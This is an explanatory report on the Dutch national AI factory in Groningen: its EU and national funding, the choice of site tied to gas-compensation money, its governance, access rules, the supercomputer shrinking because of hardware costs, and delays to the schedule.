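# The Dutch national AI factory in Groningen

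## What is the AI factory, and why was Groningen chosen?

The Dutch AI factory is a publicly funded computing facility in Groningen, in the north of the Netherlands. It consists of a supercomputer for artificial intelligence, which companies, researchers and public bodies will be able to use, and an expertise centre whose staff help them do so. The Dutch state, the region and the EU share the cost of about 202.6 million euros. By December 2026 the expertise centre was helping companies get computing time on machines elsewhere in Europe. Groningen.nieuws.nl's *Oud-topman Volksbank wordt directeur Groningse AI-fabriek* (2026) reports that the supercomputer is due in early 2028 and that the general director, the former bank executive Martijn Gribnau, starts work on 11 January 2027. The supercomputer will be smaller than planned because component prices have risen steeply, according to OOG Groningen's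 *Supercomputer voor AI-fabriek wordt kleiner dan verwacht* (2026).

### What an AI factory is

The term "AI factory" comes from the EU, which changed its law on supercomputers in 2024 to provide for them. Early Dutch documents call it an "AI facility". Kemman, Vankan and colleagues (2024) quote the legal definition in *Consequenties van beleidsopties voor een AI-fabriek*, a study by the research firm Dialogic for the Dutch government. An AI factory is an organisation, on one or more sites, that offers supercomputing services for AI. It must have a supercomputer, or a section of one, optimised for AI, a data centre to house it, and services that give AI developers access to it. It must also attract and bring together people who know how to use it. "Optimised for AI" means that the machine's main purpose is to train large general-purpose models and develop new AI applications, though it can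 do other calculations.

The requirement about people exists because supercomputers take expertise to use. A supercomputer consists of many servers working together on one task, and developers must rewrite their algorithms to run on all of them at once, which is difficult. Kemman and colleagues count this expertise as one of four basic ingredients, along with computing power, large-scale storage and the data centre itself.

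The facility is meant for the pre-commercial phase: the research, development and testing of a product before anyone sells it. A company that starts charging customers for its application is supposed to move it to a commercial provider. AI gigafactories are a different scheme. In a letter of 19 December 2025, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), ministers described them as much larger, mostly private sites for training and running the next generation of the most advanced models. (The Tweede Kamer is the lower house of the Dutch parliament, and most of the government's decisions about the AI factory are on record in letters to it.)

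The European money comes from EuroHPC, the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, through which the EU, member countries and private partners buy and run supercomputers. For the AI factories it issued one continuous call, with a closing date every few months and a decision after each. EuroHPC JU (2025) lists the results:

- December 2024, seven sites: Finland, Germany, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg, Spain and Sweden.
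- March 2025, six sites: Austria, Bulgaria, France, Germany, Poland and Slovenia.
- October 2025, six sites: Czechia, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Spain.

That makes 19 sites, with the Dutch one in the third group. The call was to close at the end of 2025, and Dutch ministers thought the money might run out before then. This explains much of the hurry described below.

### Three options

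On 4 June 2024 ministers told parliament that they were comparing three ways to give Dutch developers more computing power. Their letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de ministers van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2024), includes rough costs for each, which Kemman and colleagues refined in November.

- Use existing resources. Researchers would go on using Snellius, the national supercomputer, apply for time on EuroHPC machines abroad, or rent capacity from cloud companies. This required no new money. Ministers expected it to do the least for Dutch AI and to leave applicants the least certain of getting time.
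- Buy into AI factories abroad, with a hub in the Netherlands to help Dutch users reach them. The country already had two million euros in LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, and eight million in a French consortium. A larger role would cost between five million and some tens of millions of euros, and a bigger stake would buy more computing time.
- Build an AI factory at home. The ministers' first figure was 200 to 300 million euros in initial Dutch investment. By November the figure was at most 215 million, with further costs later on. Half of the capacity would go to users in other European countries, since EuroHPC would be paying part of the bill.

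The cabinet chose to build in the Netherlands and gave its reasons on 18 April 2025 in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de ministers van Economische Zaken* (2025). It considered Snellius unsuitable for developing very large, advanced models. If the state invested nothing, the country would build up no new expertise and would stay dependent on AI from elsewhere. Investing abroad would strengthen European cooperation, but ministers expected a weaker "flywheel effect" if the machine and its data were in another country, with fewer companies, projects and skilled people gathering around it in the Netherlands. They also wanted technology to fall back on if access to the large American models became impossible or undesirable. *Q&A AI Factory*, an internal briefing for regional decision-makers from the spring of 2025, gives the main consideration as keeping and extending AI knowledge in the Netherlands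 to depend less on countries such as the United States and China.

The case for the more expensive option depends heavily on the flywheel. Under the second option, Dutch users could also have had computing time and a Dutch centre of experts, for a fraction of the price. The extra money buys a larger Dutch share of capacity, more control, and proximity to the machine. The evidence that proximity helps is thin. Kemman and colleagues point out that people can learn to adapt algorithms to a supercomputer without physical access to it, and that very few staff need to be on site. The regional briefing says that companies and research projects spring up close to such facilities, but its examples are Silicon Valley and the Eindhoven technology region, which did not grow up around a public supercomputer. The Netherlands is now trying something close to the second option, with experts in Groningen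 and machines abroad until 2028.

The researchers behind the Dialogic study took the three options as given and ranked them on each criterion separately. They did not weigh the criteria against one another or pick a winner either. They relied largely on three written cases, one by AI researchers, one by the interior ministry and one by AiNed, a publicly funded investment programme for AI. At least two of these parties stood to gain from more computing power. The cabinet could therefore use the study to inform its choice, but the choice was political.

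The cabinet set three conditions for building the AI factory in the Netherlands. The project needed funding, electricity from an already crowded grid, and a governance structure for its public and private partners. The other two options stayed open until these conditions were met.

Parliament was less cautious. In *Motie van het lid Kathmann c.s.*, the MPs Kathmann, Vermeer and Koekkoek (2025) proposed on 16 January 2025 that the house declare that the Netherlands must set up an AI facility. They also asked the government to report every quarter on progress and funding, so that there would be results in 2026. Five days later every party except the Party for the Animals voted in favour, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Digitale infrastructuur en economie* (2025). To support their claim that a home-built facility was feasible, the three MPs cited the letter of June 2024, which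 gave only a first outline of the ministers' comparison. The Dialogic study was finished by the time of the vote, but ministers did not send it to the house until April. In a separate motion by Vermeer (2025), the house also told the government to take charge of the effects on the landscape, the energy system, water use and waste heat.

### Why Groningen

The choice of Groningen is hard to understand without its gas history. Decades of extraction from the Groningen gas field caused earthquakes that damaged homes across the province. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the state's and the gas companies' treatment of residents, and in 2023 the cabinet responded with Nij Begun ("new beginning" in the regional language), a programme under which the state has promised Groningen and the north of neighbouring Drenthe money over 30 years. The programme's Economic Agenda, which is meant to give the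 region lasting economic prospects, pays for the AI factory. A September 2025 budget table in the papers of the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025) has a line of 60 million euros for "PEGA - AI-fabriek", where PEGA is the abbreviation for the gas inquiry.

The site had to meet four main criteria: electricity, physical space, an existing community of AI companies and researchers, and the possibility of co-financing. EuroHPC insisted on the AI community. Groningen had university institutes for AI, a support hub for smaller companies, and the former Niemeyer factory, which was being redeveloped as a campus for IT firms. *Q&A AI Factory* describes the first three criteria as undisputed for Groningen, but co-financing still needed a political decision. SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research institutions, runs Snellius and was then leading the application. It surveyed the alternatives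 and concluded that no other region seemed to meet all four criteria.

That finding is weaker than it sounds, because co-financing was one of the tests and Groningen already had a fund for this kind of purpose. It is hard to say how many regions would have failed the other three. The early plans called for about 500 square metres of data centre floor, so space is unlikely to have ruled out many places. Electricity may have ruled out more. The trade publication Computable, reporting on a parliamentary debate in December 2024, called Groningen the likely winner because the power shortage was less severe in the north.

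Still, ministers were already listing the funds reserved for Groningen's economy as a possible source of money in their letter of June 2024 to the Tweede Kamer. On 11 November that year, the minister of economic affairs told MPs that Groningen was under consideration as the site, according to *Motie van het lid Vermeer* (Vermeer, 2025). The regional contribution eventually made up almost half of the Dutch share. Groningen's fund therefore seems to have influenced the choice of site as well as helping to pay for the factory. A region with power, space and researchers but no such fund would have had to find tens of millions of euros in a few months.

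No rival bid from another region appears in the record, although the choice of site was officially open. In the December debate ministers said that the race was "not yet run" and that there were other regional options. They also expected the province and the city to pay as well. Computable reported that the minister had commissioned NOM, the development agency for the north, to study the feasibility and added value of an AI factory in Groningen. In April 2025 Groningen was the only Dutch region that ministers mentioned as a site. The committee advising on the regional money asked whether other regions were being considered and, if so, how the state would decide between them, since it could not otherwise tell whether a comparison was needed. In reply it received a one-sentence statement of SURF's conclusion, which did not name the regions SURF had looked at.

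A paper by the Provincie Groningen, the provincial government, also provides for two regional hubs elsewhere in the country, one in the south and one around Amsterdam. The open contest was over where in the province to put the building, and SURF chose between three possible locations, according to OOG Groningen's *Supercomputer voor AI-fabriek komt op Zernike Campus* (2026).

### From the regional procedure to the grant

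The formal process began in the region on 10 February 2025, when the leading group of the Economic Agenda and the board of the National Programme Groningen opened the procedure for a contribution. At that stage, the region would pay only if the state did, and EuroHPC would consider an application only if the national money had been set aside.

In a letter to the Tweede Kamer on 18 April, the cabinet said it preferred to build the AI factory in the Netherlands, but admitted that no ministry had a budget for it. The education ministry had already ruled out shifting money within its own budget. The regional briefing still gave 2 May as the next closing date for applications, but the April letter gave 30 June, ten weeks after the letter.

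The cabinet fell in early June and carried on as a caretaker government. In *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, Postma, Holman and colleagues (2025) asked how the application stood. On 19 June, eleven days before the deadline, the minister of economic affairs, Vincent Karremans, replied that he was still working on a state contribution to add to the regional one.

The consortium applied on 27 June. The caretaker cabinet informed parliament the same day, in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025). By then the region had pledged up to 60 million euros, and six ministries had together found almost 70 million, most of it from economic affairs and defence. Parliament had not yet approved the necessary budget changes, so the consortium made its application conditional on that approval. The changes followed in September, with the annual budget papers.

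On 9 October 2025 EuroHPC's governing board approved the European contribution of about 71.7 million euros. Ministers reported this four days later in *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (Tweede Kamer, 2025), but said work could start only once the senate had authorised the September budget. The senate probably did so before 19 December, because in a letter to the Tweede Kamer that day ministers treated the money as reserved and no longer mentioned the condition.

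The formal grant, which awards the state and regional money to the consortium and sets the terms, took longer. On 19 December its preparation was "in the final phase". The ministers' next progress report, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026) of 1 July, gave no date for it. But by then the foundation behind the AI factory had a supervisory board and was recruiting directors, and the tenders for the supercomputer and its data centre were under way. The grant therefore most likely dates from the last days of 2025 or the first half of 2026.

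## Who pays for it, who owns it and who may use it?

The grant to the consortium covers the Dutch part of the budget, 130.935 million euros, and EuroHPC pays the rest. Ministers gave parliament the full breakdown on 19 December 2025 in *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken* (Ministerie van Economische Zaken, 2025). The percentages are calculated from their figures.

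| Contributor | Million euros | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC | 71.7 | 35.4% |
| Dutch state | 70.935 | 35.0% |
| – Economic Affairs | 31 | 15.3% |
| – Defence | 30 | 14.8% |
| – Education, Culture and Science | 3.935 | 1.9% |
| – Interior | 2 | 1.0% |
| – Agriculture | 2 | 1.0% |
| – Health | 2 | 1.0% |
| Region, from Nij Begun | 60 | 29.6% |
| Total | 202.635 | 100% |

Defence pays 42% of the state's contribution, only a million euros less than Economic Affairs, which coordinates the project. Health and agriculture, two fields that ministers often use as examples, pay two million each. When an MP asked why six ministries were paying, the minister, Karremans, replied that each had an interest in AI in its own field and that none could have paid for a facility of this size alone. According to his answers, published in Jansen and Karremans's *Vragen van het lid Frederik Jansen (FVD)*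 (2025), a little over 150 million euros goes to the computer and its running costs, and 50 million to the expertise centre.

The budget lists no contribution from the province or the city of Groningen, although ministers had expected both to contribute. The regional share of 60 million euros comes entirely from money that the state had already promised under Nij Begun, so the national treasury ultimately pays the whole Dutch part. The region can no longer spend that money on other projects.

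### SURF's first estimate

The plan was originally larger. SURF's first estimate, which regional decision-makers received in early 2025 in *Q&A AI Factory*, had these costs:

- 90 million euros to buy the supercomputer
- 80 million for the data centre and electricity
- 30 million for the expertise centre's staff
- 15 million for staff to run the computer
- 10 million for training, travel, events and management
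- 5 million for unforeseen costs

These items add up to 230 million, but the printed subtotal is 220 million. This is probably a mistake, because SURF then added 10 million for the gap between Dutch staff costs and the rate at which the EU reimburses them, for a total of 240 million. SURF assumed that the state would contribute 60 million, the region 60 million and the EU 120 million.

The EU contribution was 48.3 million lower than estimated. The ministries contributed almost 11 million more than SURF had assumed, which left the total about 37 million below the estimate. The Dutch share of the cost rose from 50% to 65%.

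The consortium seems to have lowered its subsidy request before it applied, since ministers wrote in December that EuroHPC had approved the subsidy the consortium requested. It probably did so late. In *Nederlandse AI-factory*, a presentation to Groningen's city council on 14 May 2025, Kuipers (2025) still expected EuroHPC to "largely" double the Dutch contribution, and expected 80 million euros from the ministries. The consortium submitted its bid six weeks later. It is unclear why it asked for so much less.

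Almost all of the reduction was in spending on the computer. The purchase, data centre, electricity and technical staff totalled 185 million euros in the first estimate and a little over 150 million in Karremans's answer. The expertise centre, if it includes training, management and the staff-cost gap, stayed at about 50 million. The categories may not match exactly, but the purchase budget has also fallen, from 90 million euros to the 64 million reported by OOG Groningen.

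The regional briefing described the factory's size as scalable, depending on the available money. It also said that SURF had included the financial risks in the budget and that the project would have to absorb any setbacks within it. No funder promised to cover a shortfall, so higher prices would lead to a smaller machine.

### Five members and a foundation

The consortium has five members with different tasks.

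- The Dutch AI Factory Foundation leads it. EuroHPC JU's *Netherlands* also describes the foundation as the hosting entity, the organisation responsible for housing and operating a EuroHPC computer.
- SURF takes care of the hardware. It works with EuroHPC on the purchase, arranges the data centre and will manage the machine.
- TNO provides specialists for the expertise centre, mainly in data and in building AI models. It helped create GPT-NL, a Dutch language model trained from scratch, and TNO calls itself one of the few organisations in the country with practical experience at that scale.
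- AIC4NL finds users through its national network, which includes seven regional AI hubs.
- Samenwerking Noord does the same among companies, schools and public bodies in the north.

SURF led the application at first because, according to the regional briefing, it was the only Dutch party that met EuroHPC's conditions, which included experience with supercomputers. The partners would set up a separate legal entity to run the factory only after approval.

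The project needed a separate foundation because SURF is a cooperative, which may provide at most 20% of its services to non-members, such as companies. There were also complications with VAT. The foundation solves this by becoming a member of SURF, receiving its services and dealing with the companies itself. According to the briefing, companies and the region would also have more influence over a separate body than over one of SURF's services.

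The foundation was already the lead applicant by the time of the bid on 27 June 2025, according to a memo by the Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering, the digital policy department of the economics ministry. The record contains no official explanation for the change. The most plausible reason is that the partners wanted to avoid a handover. If SURF had won the grant and signed the hosting agreement, it would have had to transfer both to the foundation before companies could make full use of the computer. SURF remained a member of the consortium, so its experience still counted towards the bid.

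The management has also changed since the early plans. In the briefing, the four original partners would have formed the supervisory board, with SURF as chair and possibly holding a veto. Lukas Roffel now chairs the board, and two directors will lead the staff. Groningen.nieuws.nl reports that the general director, Gribnau, has been an executive at Quant, an American company that makes AI systems, since September 2025.

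The funders were to stay out of day-to-day control because they provide the subsidy. They set the terms, and the foundation reports to them. The region had wanted a larger role. In *Advies AI Factory Groningen*, the Stuurgroep Economische Agenda, the steering group for the regional money, made its support conditional on the region being an equal partner in the application, development and governance. Samenwerking Noord represents the region in the consortium, as one of five members.

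### The university and the hospital

The University of Groningen and its hospital, the UMCG, are not members of the consortium and are not listed in the budget, but they have had a good deal of influence. Ronald Stolk, a senior adviser at the university, put together the team behind the Dutch application. In an interview by Corporaal (2025), *AI Factory in Groningen advances digital sovereignty*, he describes himself as having been "more or less at the heart" of it. Stolk also leads the digitisation programme of Nij Begun's Economic Agenda, which helped pay for the factory. He had previously campaigned within SURF against universities' dependence on Google and Microsoft.

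The university and the hospital both promise to contribute knowledge and hope to use the factory. The hospital's dean, Wiro Niessen, wants to analyse data from Lifelines, a long-running study of the health of people in the northern Netherlands, to find out why people fall ill and whether doctors can prevent it. He also expects hospital data to help doctors predict which treatment suits which patient, according to University of Groningen's *It is official* (2025). These plans fit the bid, because the consortium promised EuroHPC a facility with special attention to sensitive data, such as medical records. But backing the bid does not give either institution computing time, so they will have to apply for it like other researchers.

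### Who owns the computer

EuroHPC will be the economic owner of the supercomputer, according to the regional briefing. This means EuroHPC bears the costs and has the benefits of ownership, even though the machine will be in Groningen and Dutch staff will run it. EuroHPC also runs the tender and buys the machine. When the briefing was written, the partners had not yet decided who would own the other parts of the factory. The data centre will be on the site of Eurofiber, a private company, where SURF is housing the computer for the consortium, according to OOG Groningen.

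In December 2025, however, Karremans told parliament that both the funding and the ownership were divided between national and European contributions. The two statements are compatible if by "ownership" he meant control over the computing time, as he may have, since he went on to explain who decides about each part of it. Either way, the Dutch state does not own the machine outright.

### Who may use it

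Only the outline of the access rules is settled. According to TNO, half of the computing time goes to EuroHPC's European calls and half to Dutch projects, which also have to apply through open calls. EuroHPC's rules apply to the European half. The consortium and the national and regional funders jointly decide on the Dutch half, for which innovative small and medium-sized companies, researchers and public bodies may apply. Karremans said in Jansen and Karremans that the partners still had to set up a procedure for submitting and judging these applications. State secretary Aerdts did not mention one in the July 2026 progress letter to the Tweede Kamer.

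An equal split of computing time made sense when the EU was going to pay half, but it now pays 35% of the total budget. That figure is slightly unfair as a measure of the EU's share of the computer, because the budget includes an expertise centre that mainly serves Dutch users. Even if EuroHPC's whole grant went to the computer and its running costs, it would cover about 47% of them. The Dutch funders therefore pay for slightly more of the computer than their users get.

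In return, Dutch users can apply for time on machines abroad. KOWW, a Drenthe centre of expertise on invasive water plants, has already done so. It is building a platform that recognises underwater plant species from drone images, and the University of Groningen's supercomputer was not powerful enough to train it. EuroHPC's reviewers rejected KOWW's first application because it contained too little technical information. The AI factory's expertise centre helped with a second application, which the reviewers approved within two days. KOWW's technical partners now train the platform on a supercomputer in Bulgaria. KOWW was the first Dutch party to get into the European network through a call for applications, according to GIC's *Eerste Noordelijke organisatie profiteert al van Groningse AI-fabriek*.

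The early plan for the Dutch half was separate calls for science, smaller companies and government, with no group taking priority. SURF would not judge the content of applications. The briefing's model was the existing procedure for Snellius, under which researchers can apply at any time and a committee of the research council NWO meets six times a year to assess the large requests.

**Price.** Start-ups are meant to be able to compute for free or almost free. This is in line with European practice, as AI factories offer free, customised support to start-ups and smaller companies, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories*. On the Finnish machine, LUMI, research and EU-funded collaborative projects can get free time, but other industrial users pay for what they use. In early 2025 it was still uncertain whether state aid rules would allow large companies to use the Groningen computer directly.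 They might instead lend staff to the expertise centre for one day a week, to learn there while staying on their employer's payroll.

**Commercial use.** The end of the pre-commercial phase is hard to define, since developers often keep training a model after its first customers have started using it. According to the briefing, the first phase of production could still run in the AI factory, after which a commercial provider would take over, preferably in the same data centre. Ideally, the customer would notice little change apart from being invoiced by a different company. Under TNO's later, stricter description, the AI factory will not run AI services or aim for commercial launches. It still has to be decided whether a start-up with its first ten paying customers may use the AI factory.

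The steering group wanted at least 25% of the computing capacity to go to calls that parties in Groningen and North Drenthe help draw up and in which they have priority. It also wanted 25% of the expertise centre's effort to go to the region, and asked the state to include both conditions in the terms of the subsidy. Since half of the computing capacity is for European calls, the region would get at least half of the Dutch share.

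The regional briefing was more cautious. It advised against a very rigid percentage, because part of the machine could then stand idle while users elsewhere waited, and suggested a separate call for the north as one alternative. The region then pledged 60 million euros, the most that the steering group had recommended. It is uncertain whether the region got its reserved quarter in return. Ministers did not mention a reserved share in their letters of December 2025 and July 2026, and TNO refers only to "Dutch projects". Northern priority is best treated as a condition the region set, which companies in Groningen cannot yet rely on as a right.

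**Defence.** Regional decision-makers asked in early 2025 whether the factory would exclude military work. They were told that the defence ministry had shown interest, that the terms had not yet been discussed, and that the consortium would write the rules with the ministries. Karremans later listed defence and security among the fields the factory should serve. He said government bodies could apply through the calls, request time to train models and use the expertise centre. The record contains neither a reserved share for Defence nor a ban on military applications. If TNO's description holds, the ministry could train and test a model in Groningen but would have to run it elsewhere.

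### After 2031

The early plans covered 2025 to 2031. EuroHPC's grant was to last five of those years, or three for the expertise centre. The computer was originally due to start in 2026 but is now due in early 2028. Unless the funders extend the period, they will have paid for less than four years of use.

Nobody has promised money beyond the current funding. According to *Q&A AI Factory*, comparable facilities always need money for major upgrades after about five years, and the Dutch one will not earn enough to pay for its own. The briefing considered it possible but difficult to cover even the running costs from income, because the factory would then have to compete with the large foreign cloud companies while paying high energy prices. It expected new European funding calls, for which the Netherlands would again have to provide part of the money. The region may not be willing to contribute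 again, because the Stuurgroep Economische Agenda stipulated that its contribution was in principle a one-off.

In 2029 the consortium must carry out a midterm review of how the factory is being set up, on the funders' instructions and at their expense. Because the consortium is reviewing itself, this is a weak check, although the members must also cooperate if the funders want a separate evaluation of the policy. If the computer opens on schedule, the reviewers will have only one to two years of use to assess. The consortium's final report is due within 26 weeks of the end of the project.

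## What is being built, and why is it smaller and later than planned?

In early 2025 SURF planned a supercomputer with about 2,000 GPUs, the processors used to train and run most AI models. *Q&A AI Factory* describes it as roughly five times the size of Snellius. SURF now expects a smaller machine, though nobody has announced how much smaller, and it will be available to users in early 2028 instead of mid-2026. The official reason for the smaller size is higher component prices, but the computer's budget had also shrunk. The delay is due more to the first schedule, which left far too little time for the tenders.

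### The machine as planned

The plan called for a power supply of 6 MW, a figure SURF derived from the tender for a French AI supercomputer. SURF expected the Groningen computer to draw 70% of that on average, or 4.2 MW, which comes to about 37 GWh a year. The present computer, Snellius, draws about 1.5 MW (Berg, 2026, *We moeten AI-faciliteiten duurzaam exploiteren*), or some 13 GWh a year. The new computer would therefore use almost three times as much electricity.

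The 37 GWh may not include cooling. SURF wanted a data centre with a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of at most 1.2, which means the whole building uses no more than 1.2 times as much electricity as its computers. If the 4.2 MW is for the computers alone, the total could be as high as 44 GWh.

SURF also asked for certified green electricity and a fixed energy price for a set period. It wanted the option of connecting the AI servers to a single power feed and switching them off temporarily, since people training a model can save their work and continue later. The briefing also mentions varying the available computing capacity with the weather, presumably to reduce it when there is little wind or sun.

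Much of the design is still open. The tender page, EuroHPC JU's *Acquisition, delivery, installation & hardware and software maintenance of "NLAIF" AI-optimised supercomputer* (2026), does not prescribe a number of GPUs. Its requirements are for a system that improves on existing ones in performance for its total cost, ease of use for AI developers, versatility, security, reliability for industry and energy efficiency. The security requirement includes "secure processing environments", which are shielded parts of the system for sensitive data. The consortium needs these to keep its promise to EuroHPC about medical records and similar data.

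### Why it is getting smaller

In August 2026 Axel Berg, who supervises the tenders for the computer and the data centre at SURF, said that the computer would be smaller than intended. OOG Groningen reported that the 64 million euros set aside for it was no longer enough because processors, memory and storage had become much more expensive. Large technology companies want more AI hardware than manufacturers can supply. Some memory chips cost five times as much as a year earlier, according to Deloitte figures cited by Monterie (2026) in *Ai-supercomputer Groningen boet aan rekenkracht in door oplopende kosten*, and new production capacity is not expected until 2029 or 2030.

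Prices only partly explain why the machine is smaller. The 90 million euros in SURF's first estimate came to 45,000 euros per GPU, including its share of the storage, network and other parts. At that price, 64 million euros buys about 1,400 GPUs, so the budget alone would have cut the number of GPUs by almost 30%. If the price per GPU rose by a quarter, the number would fall to about 1,140, and if it rose by half, to about 950. These numbers are only illustrative, since the first estimate was rough and suppliers quote a price for a whole system.

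The money may also have to cover more than SURF first assumed. The first estimate mentioned only the purchase, but the official notice, EuroHPC JU's *Acquisition, delivery, installation and hardware and software maintenance of NLAIF Supercomputer* (2026), describes a 72-month contract that includes installation and maintenance, valued at 64.1 million euros excluding VAT. It is unclear when the budget fell. OOG Groningen dates the 64 million to early 2025, but the regional briefing from that period still gave 90 million.

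EuroHPC opened the tender on 11 March 2026, and suppliers had until 4 May to ask to take part. In this procedure, called a competitive dialogue, EuroHPC invites up to ten candidates, discusses their solutions with them and can eliminate some at each stage. This suits an unstable market better than a fixed specification would, because the two sides can still adjust the design to what the money buys. EuroHPC will award a single contract, and Monterie expects the procedure to end in January 2027. Berg could not give a number of GPUs while the procedure was under way, so there is no official new size.

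Berg argues that people should look mainly at what users can do with the computer, which also depends on its set-up, software and security. The number of GPUs is indeed a poor measure on its own, because newer GPUs are faster: 1,400 of those on sale in 2027 could well do more than 2,000 from early 2025. But good software cannot fully make up for having fewer processors. The machine has to be powerful enough to train advanced models and also serve as a "workhorse" for start-ups, researchers and public bodies. The smaller it is, the more a few large training runs will limit everyone else's use of it.

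### Two sites in the city

The expertise centre is in the Niemeyer building, a former tobacco factory. In June 2025 Silicon Canals, a technology news site, named the building as the preferred site for the whole AI factory, but SURF was already planning to put the computer in a separate data centre.

Four parties in the province responded to SURF's market consultation in early 2025. SURF strongly preferred an existing building because EuroHPC wanted to move quickly and the permit process might delay a new one. The final choice was between three locations. One was Eurofiber's data centre on the Zernike Campus, the university and business campus in the north of the city. Another was De Halm, a former strawboard factory in Hoogkerk, for which someone had already applied for a permit to house a supercomputer, according to GIC's *Supercomputer komt mogelijk naar voormalige Strokartonfabriek in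 Hoogkerk*. The third, elsewhere in the province, has not been made public.

In September 2026, SURF awarded the contract to Eurofiber Cloud Infra (Monterie, 2026, *Eurofiber gaat Groningse ai-fabriek huisvesten voor SURF*). The criteria included price, a feasible schedule, sovereignty, sustainability and service quality. SURF afterwards emphasised sustainability, citing reasons related to water, heat and the electricity grid.

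SURF says that the data centre uses no drinking water or surface water for cooling. IO+'s *Eurofiber to host AI facility in Groningen* (2026), which largely repeats the company's own account, says that the cooling system uses no water at all. That is probably shorthand, because SURF's early requirements specified coolant running directly over the chips and cooling water entering the racks at 35°C or more. The water can circulate in a closed loop, so the system does not have to evaporate tap water to remove heat, as some data centres do.

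The data centre is connected to WarmteStad, Groningen's heat network. Eurofiber claims that the network will reuse virtually all the data centre's heat, warm about 2,000 homes and cut CO2 emissions by about 85%. The number of homes is plausible. Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so the machine as first planned would give off about 18 MWh a year for each home, more than an average Dutch home needs. A computer with 1,400 GPUs would still give off about 13 MWh per home if its power use fell in proportion. Reusing virtually all the heat is less plausible, because homes need little heating in summer. The 85% figure can't be checked, because IO+ does not give Eurofiber's baseline.

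GIC's *Supercomputer voor Groningse AI-Fabriek komt op Zernike Campus* reports SURF's claim that the computer will not add to grid congestion because the data centre already has a connection. This saves SURF from waiting for a new connection, but the computer will still draw several megawatts, and neither SURF nor Eurofiber has said how much of the existing connection's capacity is free. Eurofiber says it designed the facility with the grid operator and will use measures such as batteries, which can reduce the draw at busy times. It also claims that the facility will help reduce congestion, but gives no figures to support this.

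SURF may later want more power and space at the same site. Snellius reaches the end of its economic life in 2027. The early plan was to house its successor and a quantum computer next to the AI supercomputer, with separate funding. SURF estimated that the two machines would need another 3 to 5 MW and 600 to 800 square metres. It is unclear whether the Eurofiber contract leaves room for them.

### The schedule

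Some dates in the table are for the computer's first use, and others are for full capacity. They come from official documents and news reports, including Bits&Chips' *Groningen gets AI factory*.

| Date of statement | Source | Expertise centre | Supercomputer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | *Q&A AI Factory* | – | Installed and in use in the first half of 2026 |
| May 2025 | Kuipers | First quarter of 2026 | Second or third quarter of 2026 |
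| June 2025 | Silicon Canals | – | Full capacity by early 2027 |
| October 2025 | Bits&Chips | 2026 | Full capacity in 2027 |
| December 2025 | Tweede Kamer | April 2026 | Open in late 2027 or early 2028 |
| July 2026 | Tweede Kamer | Mid-2026 | Fully available in early 2028 |
| September 2026 | OOG Groningen | At work | Fully operational in early 2028 |

The computer is due to reach full capacity about a year later than the consortium's supporters expected when the consortium applied in June 2025. The delay is at least a year and a half compared with the first plans.

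The price rises probably explain little of the delay. In December 2025, three months before the tender opened and eight months before Berg said the machine would shrink, ministers already expected it in late 2027 or early 2028. The first schedule was unrealistic. In May 2025 Kuipers expected EuroHPC's decision in August and a working computer by the third quarter of 2026, which left about a year to choose a supplier, build the machine and install it. EuroHPC decided in October and opened the tender in March 2026. Choosing a supplier will take around ten months, and delivery and installation should then take about another year.

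The data centre was late too. SURF had told interested parties that the site must be available by 1 February 2026, but it did not award the contract until that September, and the building work is planned for 2027. Even if the computer had been delivered on the original schedule, there would have been no data centre ready to house it. Only the tender for the data centre had finished when state secretary Aerdts visited Niemeyer on 21 September, although OOG Groningen and GIC both described the visit as a celebration of the tender for the supercomputer.

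An opening in early 2028 is possible but leaves little room for setbacks. Eurofiber has to prepare the data centre in the same year that the supplier has to deliver and install the computer, and a delay to either would delay the opening. Monterie reports supply problems as well as high prices, and Berg has said that market uncertainty also affects the schedule.

### What already works

The expertise centre also started later than planned, but by August 2026 it was helping applicants get time on machines abroad, which is its main task until the Groningen computer opens. In December 2025 ministers said this would let future users gain experience and start projects early, so that they can make good use of the Groningen machine from the beginning.

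The early plan included a much wider range of services, such as a helpdesk, ready-made software for different groups of users, advice on making models run faster, secure environments for testing, and models already trained by others. The centre would also offer reliable datasets, possibly from sources such as Statistics Netherlands, anonymised hospital records and the archive of the Dutch public broadcaster. Many of these services will be of limited use until a computer is available.

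KOWW, the centre for invasive water plants, now trains its platform in Bulgaria. It is the first northern user that the expertise centre helped to get computing time, and Edwin Kuipers of AIC4NL was among those who helped with its second application. The platform should help water managers monitor and control invasive species more quickly and cheaply. Municipalities, provinces and water boards, mostly in the north, are helping to develop it, and a first partner from England has joined, according to GIC.

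GIC's claim that KOWW could not have developed the platform without the AI factory goes too far. Dutch organisations could already apply for time on EuroHPC machines before the Netherlands decided to build its own, and Groningen's contribution was help with the paperwork and technical details. That help was clearly valuable, since KOWW's second application succeeded after its first had failed. But this is only one case, and it is evidence for the value of the expertise centre rather than the computer.

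The centre has been working without a general director. Gribnau starts in the post on 11 January 2027 and will join a management team that is still being put together. He studied in Groningen, ran the Volksbank from 2020 to 2024 and earlier held senior positions at the bank ING and the American insurer Genworth Financial. The supervisory board chose him for his experience with AI and with introducing it in companies, according to OOG Groningen's *Martijn Gribnau algemeen directeur AI-fabriek in Groningen* (2026).

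Within 100 days, Gribnau wants to have a plan with a few clear goals that both the consortium and the users support. He says the factory should be able to show that AI helps companies make better products and researchers make discoveries faster. He will have little say over the size of the computer, because EuroHPC expects to choose the supplier in the month he starts.

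## Will it make the Netherlands less dependent, and is it worth the money?

The AI factory will make Dutch developers less dependent on foreign computers when they train AI models. It will do little to reduce their dependence on American chips, or on the American cloud services that run many finished products. Whether this is worth 202.6 million euros depends largely on how many Dutch organisations want to train their own models, which the government's study could not establish.

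### The case for independence

In June 2025 Vincent Karremans, the minister of economic affairs, argued that anyone who does not develop AI themselves depends on others. He called a strong Dutch AI infrastructure an absolute necessity, according to Silicon Canals.

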